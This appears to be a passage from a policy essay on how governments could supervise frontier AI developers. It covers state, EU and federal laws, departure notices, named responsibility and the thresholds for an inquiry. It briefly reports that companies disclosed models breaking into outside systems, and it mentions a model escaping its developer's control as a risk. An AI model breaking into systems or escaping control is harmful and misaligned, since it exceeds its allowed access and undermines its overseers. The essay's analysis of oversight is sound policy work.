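Lesser incidents are more common, but simply counting them would make good grades look like a danger sign. By the end of July 2026, the two highest-ranked companies in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. These companies have some of the most capable models, test them heavily and publish more about what goes wrong, so they have more incidents to find and are more likely to report them. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August.

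A fairer test would use outcomes that do not depend on a company's willingness to admit problems. Before each review, graders could record their estimate of the probability that an evaluator with full access will find a serious monitoring failure at each company. The evaluator would then run the same checks at every company without seeing the estimates. Within a few years, this could show whether people grading from public documents can tell a well-controlled company from one that only describes its controls well, though it would not show whether the grades predict catastrophe.

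## How a supervisor could act on warning signs

A poor grade from an outside panel has no legal effect on an AI developer. A US bank supervisor can question a bank's staff, record the weaknesses it finds, and restrict the bank if managers don't correct them. In December 2026 no government had all of those powers over AI developers, though the European Union came closest. California relied mostly on published documents and incident reports, New York was about to do the same, and Congress had passed nothing comparable.

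### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for the developers it covers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before offering a new frontier model to others, sending their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

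The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer can violate the law by failing to follow its own published framework, so the framework now has some legal force, although the company still writes it. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Lawmakers softened the bill before they passed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The law treats a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and for a company of that size the maximum penalty is:

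$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of a year's revenue

Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This makes incident reports less useful as early warnings, since many will arrive only after the damage. The risk assessments could help more. Under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state does not have to release these summaries under its public records law, so companies can be franker, but outsiders cannot check what they wrote.

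SB 53 also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits it with creating a secure channel for reports, protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors lost their protection, and the strongest provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A head of safety would probably qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have.

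New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, much of it follows California's law, but companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Braidwood, who heads the company GLACIS, gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That department supervises banks and closed Signature in 2023, so it has experience of judging how firms are run, though its record is mixed.

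In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, obtain access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

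Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter resembles the management rating more than anything in the two American laws does. Signatories must make named parts of the organisation clearly responsible for managing risks and give the people in charge adequate resources, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

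Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also agree, in Measure 8.3, to promote a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the examples: leaders should set the tone, staff should be independent enough to assess risks without bias, and managers should respond properly to internal reports. CSET adds that employees should be able to challenge decisions. An examiner could test all of this by talking to staff.

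The Commission would have more trouble enforcing it. Companies need not sign the EU's code of practice, and Meta declined to in 2025. The AI Act's binding duties concern model risks, incidents and security, so a poor risk culture is probably not a breach in itself. The Commission would have to show that the culture had led to a breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment. US bank examiners would face a similar hurdle under the material-risk threshold that the FFIEC proposed in May 2026.

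### Proposals before Congress

Congress was interested in AI safety in 2026 but slow to act. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. There were still no new laws on 2 December, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

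Warning signs affect legislators, though not in proportion to how much the signs reveal. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's sources as saying that three senators from both parties worked on a safety bill that September largely because of Coxon's resignation. Since Coxon's complaint was about the whole industry, it was a better reason to consider new rules than to investigate Anthropic.

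The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would protect employees who report serious AI dangers or security weaknesses as well as violations of the law. The broader coverage matters because ordinary whistleblower statutes cover reports of illegal conduct, and much risky AI development is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) made this argument in August. The bill had not become law by early December.

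Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes federal incident reports, licensed independent verifiers and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The daily penalty would make long delays expensive, which supervisors had no way to do at Signature. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules. The bill would also override state safeguards. So would a Senate draft from September, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), that would let the government block unsafe models. A federal law could therefore leave supervisors with less information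 about AI developers than California already collects, depending on what replaced the state rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published his own outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He asks for five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over how fast the industry's capabilities advance. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls. Amodei would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

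An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. No departure or broken promise could meet that standard on its own. A strict standard is reasonable for blocking a model, but supervisors also need a way to act on weak management before the danger is imminent.

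David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit its leading firms. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large laboratories with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits, while companies that make many small custom models cannot.

Sacks's point is a good reason to exempt small developers, as California does from its heavier requirements. It is a weaker objection to supervising the few companies at the frontier, where the rules would apply mainly to Anthropic and its largest rivals. Exempting small firms also carries a risk, since VandeHei and Allen note that people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Sacks's argument also leaves out another kind of capture, in which evaluators become too close to the companies they evaluate.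 Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its views.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. One academic whom Stanton interviewed expected President Trump to veto any AI regulation, while another thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

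### Notices of departure

Two devices from financial regulation could make warning signs easier for a supervisor to use. The first is compulsory notice, which listed US companies already give on Form 8-K when directors, top executives or auditors leave. The rules treat directors and executives differently:

- If a director resigns over a known disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the circumstances. It must show the director what it has written, and file any letter in which the director says whether the account is right.
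- If a chief executive or finance chief leaves, the company must report the fact and the date but need not give a reason.

The director's rule would suit AI developers better. A company could notify the supervisor whenever a board member, the head of a safety function or an outside evaluator left, and say whether there had been a disagreement over safety. The person leaving would see the notice and could reply in confidence. The supervisor would then have the company's dated account of every such departure, and the person's own if they replied, instead of relying on social media. It could also calculate a normal rate of turnover.

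The rule would also have to cover transfers, or it would miss cases like OpenAI's in 2024, when it reassigned its catastrophic-risk lead without announcing it. The rule should also define the posts it covers by their duties, because a company could otherwise avoid giving notice by changing a job title.

Companies will often write that someone left for personal reasons. This will sometimes be true, but in other cases the person will have agreed to the wording in return for money. The right to reply to the company's explanation therefore does little unless the law also cancels any agreement that would stop the person from using it.

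### Named responsibility

The second device is the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to hold any executive responsible for a bank's failures. A bank needs regulators' approval before appointing someone to a senior post such as chief risk officer. It must also give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

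Bank regulators can fine individual executives. In 2018, many TSB customers lost access to their accounts when the bank moved to a new computer system. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. Also in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. They also made Barclays report to them each year on how it handled whistleblowing.

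An AI developer's supervisor could see from the statements which duties had no owner on the day someone left, and could ask who now had the authority to stop a launch.

A company might name its head of safety as the person responsible for everything that goes wrong. If the head of safety can only advise, the statement should assign responsibility for a release to the executive who approves it. Personal liability can also make managers defensive, and they may commission reports mainly to prove that they took reasonable steps.

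### From a notice to a restriction

A supervisor could combine these devices with the way bank examiners handle a weakness. The table compares each step in that process with the closest power that supervisors had over AI developers in December 2026.

| Step | What the supervisor does | Closest current power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Receives a report of a departure, a complaint or a changed commitment | California's incident reports and whistleblower channel; Form 8-K at listed companies |
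| 2. Verification | Checks basic facts and asks whether the sign is unusual | Published frameworks; EU requests for information |
| 3. Interviews and documents | Tests specific claims against records and talks to staff in private | EU requests for information and access to models; evaluators whom a company has invited in |
| 4. Reply | Shows the company its draft conclusions and corrects mistakes | The Commission must hear a company before fining it |
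| 5. Finding | States the weakness in writing and sets a deadline | The Commission can request corrective measures and make a company's offers binding |
| 6. Restriction | Limits what the company may do until it corrects the weakness | EU limits on offering a model, recalls and fines |

The EU's power to make a company's offers binding deserves more attention. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, the provider can propose its own remedy. Once the Commission accepts the remedy by formal decision, the provider can no longer reword it in response to a competitor's release. This partly solves the problem that companies can reword voluntary commitments.

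Current law is weakest at the third step. Documents show that someone signed an approval, but a supervisor often has to interview that person to learn whether they felt able to refuse.

The supervisor, like the company, needs deadlines. If a supervisor's report to an AI developer were as late as the FDIC's last report to Signature Bank, it could describe models the company had already replaced.

### A head of safety resigns

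Suppose the head of safety at a large AI developer resigns, and a supervisor has all of the powers above. Four business days later, the company files a notice in which it says she left for a better job and there was no disagreement. She replies that the notice is incomplete, and says the company had started using a new model internally before her team finished the tests required by the company's own framework.

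The supervisor spends the next week checking the facts. The team leader who resigned is joining a competitor for more pay. Four of the 25 people on her team left in the past year, a 16 percent rate that is unremarkable for the industry. So far her resignation looks fairly ordinary. Her claim about the tests is more useful because it is specific. Her deputy has taken over, but nobody has told the deputy in writing whether the job includes the power to delay a model. The supervisor opens an inquiry into the claim about the tests and the deputy's unclear authority.

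Over three weeks, examiners read the test results and approval records for that model and the two before it. They interview 12 people in private, chosen by job title so that nobody can tell who criticised the company. The 12 include the executive who approved the model and two researchers who had thought the head of safety was too cautious. The examiners find that 14 of the 20 required tests were complete on the day the company began using the model. The executive had signed an exception, though the framework has no provision for exceptions. The two earlier models had passed every test in time, and the new one has caused no known harm.

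The company gets two weeks to reply. It shows that two of the six missing tests applied only to public release, and the examiners correct their draft. It also argues that the other four were unlikely to find anything. The examiners accept that this may be true, but the company could not have known it at the time.

About two months after the resignation, the supervisor issues a finding that the company used a model without four required tests and that the executive who wanted the model also approved the exception. The company has 60 days to write a rule for exceptions, assign decisions on exceptions to someone who does not report to that executive, and confirm the deputy's authority in writing. The supervisor gives no opinion in the finding on whether the head of safety was right to resign.

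When the deadline passes, the examiners look at how the company handled its next model. If it followed the new rule, they close the finding. If it did not, the supervisor proposes a restriction that fits the weakness, barring the company from using a more capable model internally until an outside evaluator confirms that the required tests are complete. The company can contest the proposal at a hearing. The supervisor lifts the restriction once the company has followed its own rule for two models in a row.

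Most inquiries would probably end sooner. If the records had shown that all 20 tests were complete, the supervisor would have sent a short private letter and closed the case within about a month.

### When a sign justifies an inquiry

The supervisor in this example learned of a possible weakness in the first week but considered a restriction only months later, after the company had failed to correct it. US bank law works in a similar order, since a poor management rating permits harsher treatment only if the bank leaves the problem uncorrected. The reason is partly fairness, but it also follows from the costs. A supervisor should take a step if:

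chance that the weakness is real × harm the step would prevent > cost of the step

Suppose, for illustration, that an inquiry imposes a burden equal to 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 units if the weakness is real. The inquiry is worthwhile when the chance that the weakness is real exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. If a restriction that delays a model imposes a burden of 40 units and would prevent 80, that chance must exceed 50 percent.

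Say that 10 percent of developers have a serious weakness in their controls, and that the head of safety is twice as likely to leave one of them. After a departure the odds are:

(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 2 ≈ 0.22, or a probability of about 18 percent

That is enough to justify an inquiry but well short of enough to justify a restriction. If the supervisor then finds evidence that is ten times as common at badly controlled companies as at others, the odds rise to about 2.2, a probability of 69 percent, and a restriction becomes reasonable. If the evidence is only a fifth as common at badly controlled companies, the probability falls to about 4 percent and the supervisor can stop.

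Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone will say that 80 units is far too low. If the restriction would prevent 500 units of harm, the threshold falls to 8 percent. The resignation alone would then justify the restriction, but so would the original estimate of 10 percent, before anyone resigned. With stakes that high, the argument supports restricting every frontier developer and gives little reason to single out a company because its head of safety left. One such restriction is Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

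Some evidence calls for immediate action instead of a finding and a deadline. If examiners discovered that a model was attacking outside systems, the supervisor should be able to stop it that day and hold the hearing afterwards. US bank supervisors can act similarly by issuing a temporary cease-and-desist order, which takes effect as soon as they serve it. The bank then has ten days to challenge the order in court. Because the order responds to the danger itself, the supervisor would not need to first decide whether the company was well run.

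### Arbitrary decisions and hidden evidence

A supervisor with these powers could treat similar companies differently. This is a serious worry because the banking evidence shows that a bank's grade depended noticeably on which examiner it was assigned. An administration could also open inquiries into companies because they had annoyed it. Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models partly to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

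The supervisor could publish a list of events that trigger an inquiry, which would limit its discretion at the start, when it has the least evidence. Before it imposes any restriction, two teams could read the file separately and record their conclusions before comparing them. The company should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to someone outside the supervisory body. Raising the standard of proof for a poor grade, as the FFIEC proposed for banks, would delay the finding as well as the restriction, even when the supervisor would only be asking the company to write down who can approve an exception, which takes very little work.

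Concealment is harder to prevent, because if a resignation or a written complaint can start an inquiry, managers have a reason to discuss problems by phone, use disappearing messages and pay people to leave quietly. Banks have less to gain from hiding such signs because examiners visit regularly anyway, and a warning sign mostly affects when they come and what they look at. AI developers would need routine inspections for the same reason. Without them, the supervisor would spend its time at companies whose staff speak freely and rarely visit those whose staff are afraid to.

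### Dissent and candour

An inquiry could also harm the staff it relies on. Colleagues may blame the person whose resignation brought in the examiners, and a company may prefer to appoint a head of safety who is unlikely to raise concerns. Automatic notices reduce this pressure because every departure from a listed post triggers one, so nobody has to accuse the company. Choosing interviewees by the post they hold gives some protection to those who stay. In a team of five, though, managers will often guess who said what, and only a credible penalty for retaliation will help. The Barclays case suggests that the penalty should fall on the executive personally as well as on the company.

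Companies may also respond by promising and admitting less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Supervisors would welcome that consistency, but more caution about making commitments could leave the public with fewer promises to check.

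A supervisor can reduce the damage by punishing concealment much more heavily than an admitted weakness. A company that thinks only about penalties will disclose a problem if:

penalty after disclosure < chance of discovery × penalty after concealment

If a company expects a 25 percent chance of discovery and a penalty of 8 units for hiding a problem, it will disclose the problem as long as the penalty for disclosing it is below 2. If the penalty is 8 either way, it will stay silent. But disclosure should not excuse the company from fixing the problem, or it could report the same one every year and do nothing about it.

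California's good-faith exemption similarly protects honest mistakes, but people could dispute what counts as "reasonable under the circumstances". A supervisor could make the test clearer by comparing a company's public statement with what its staff were telling executives on the same date. If the staff were wrong too, the company made an honest mistake. If they had the facts right and the company published something else, the good-faith defence should fail.
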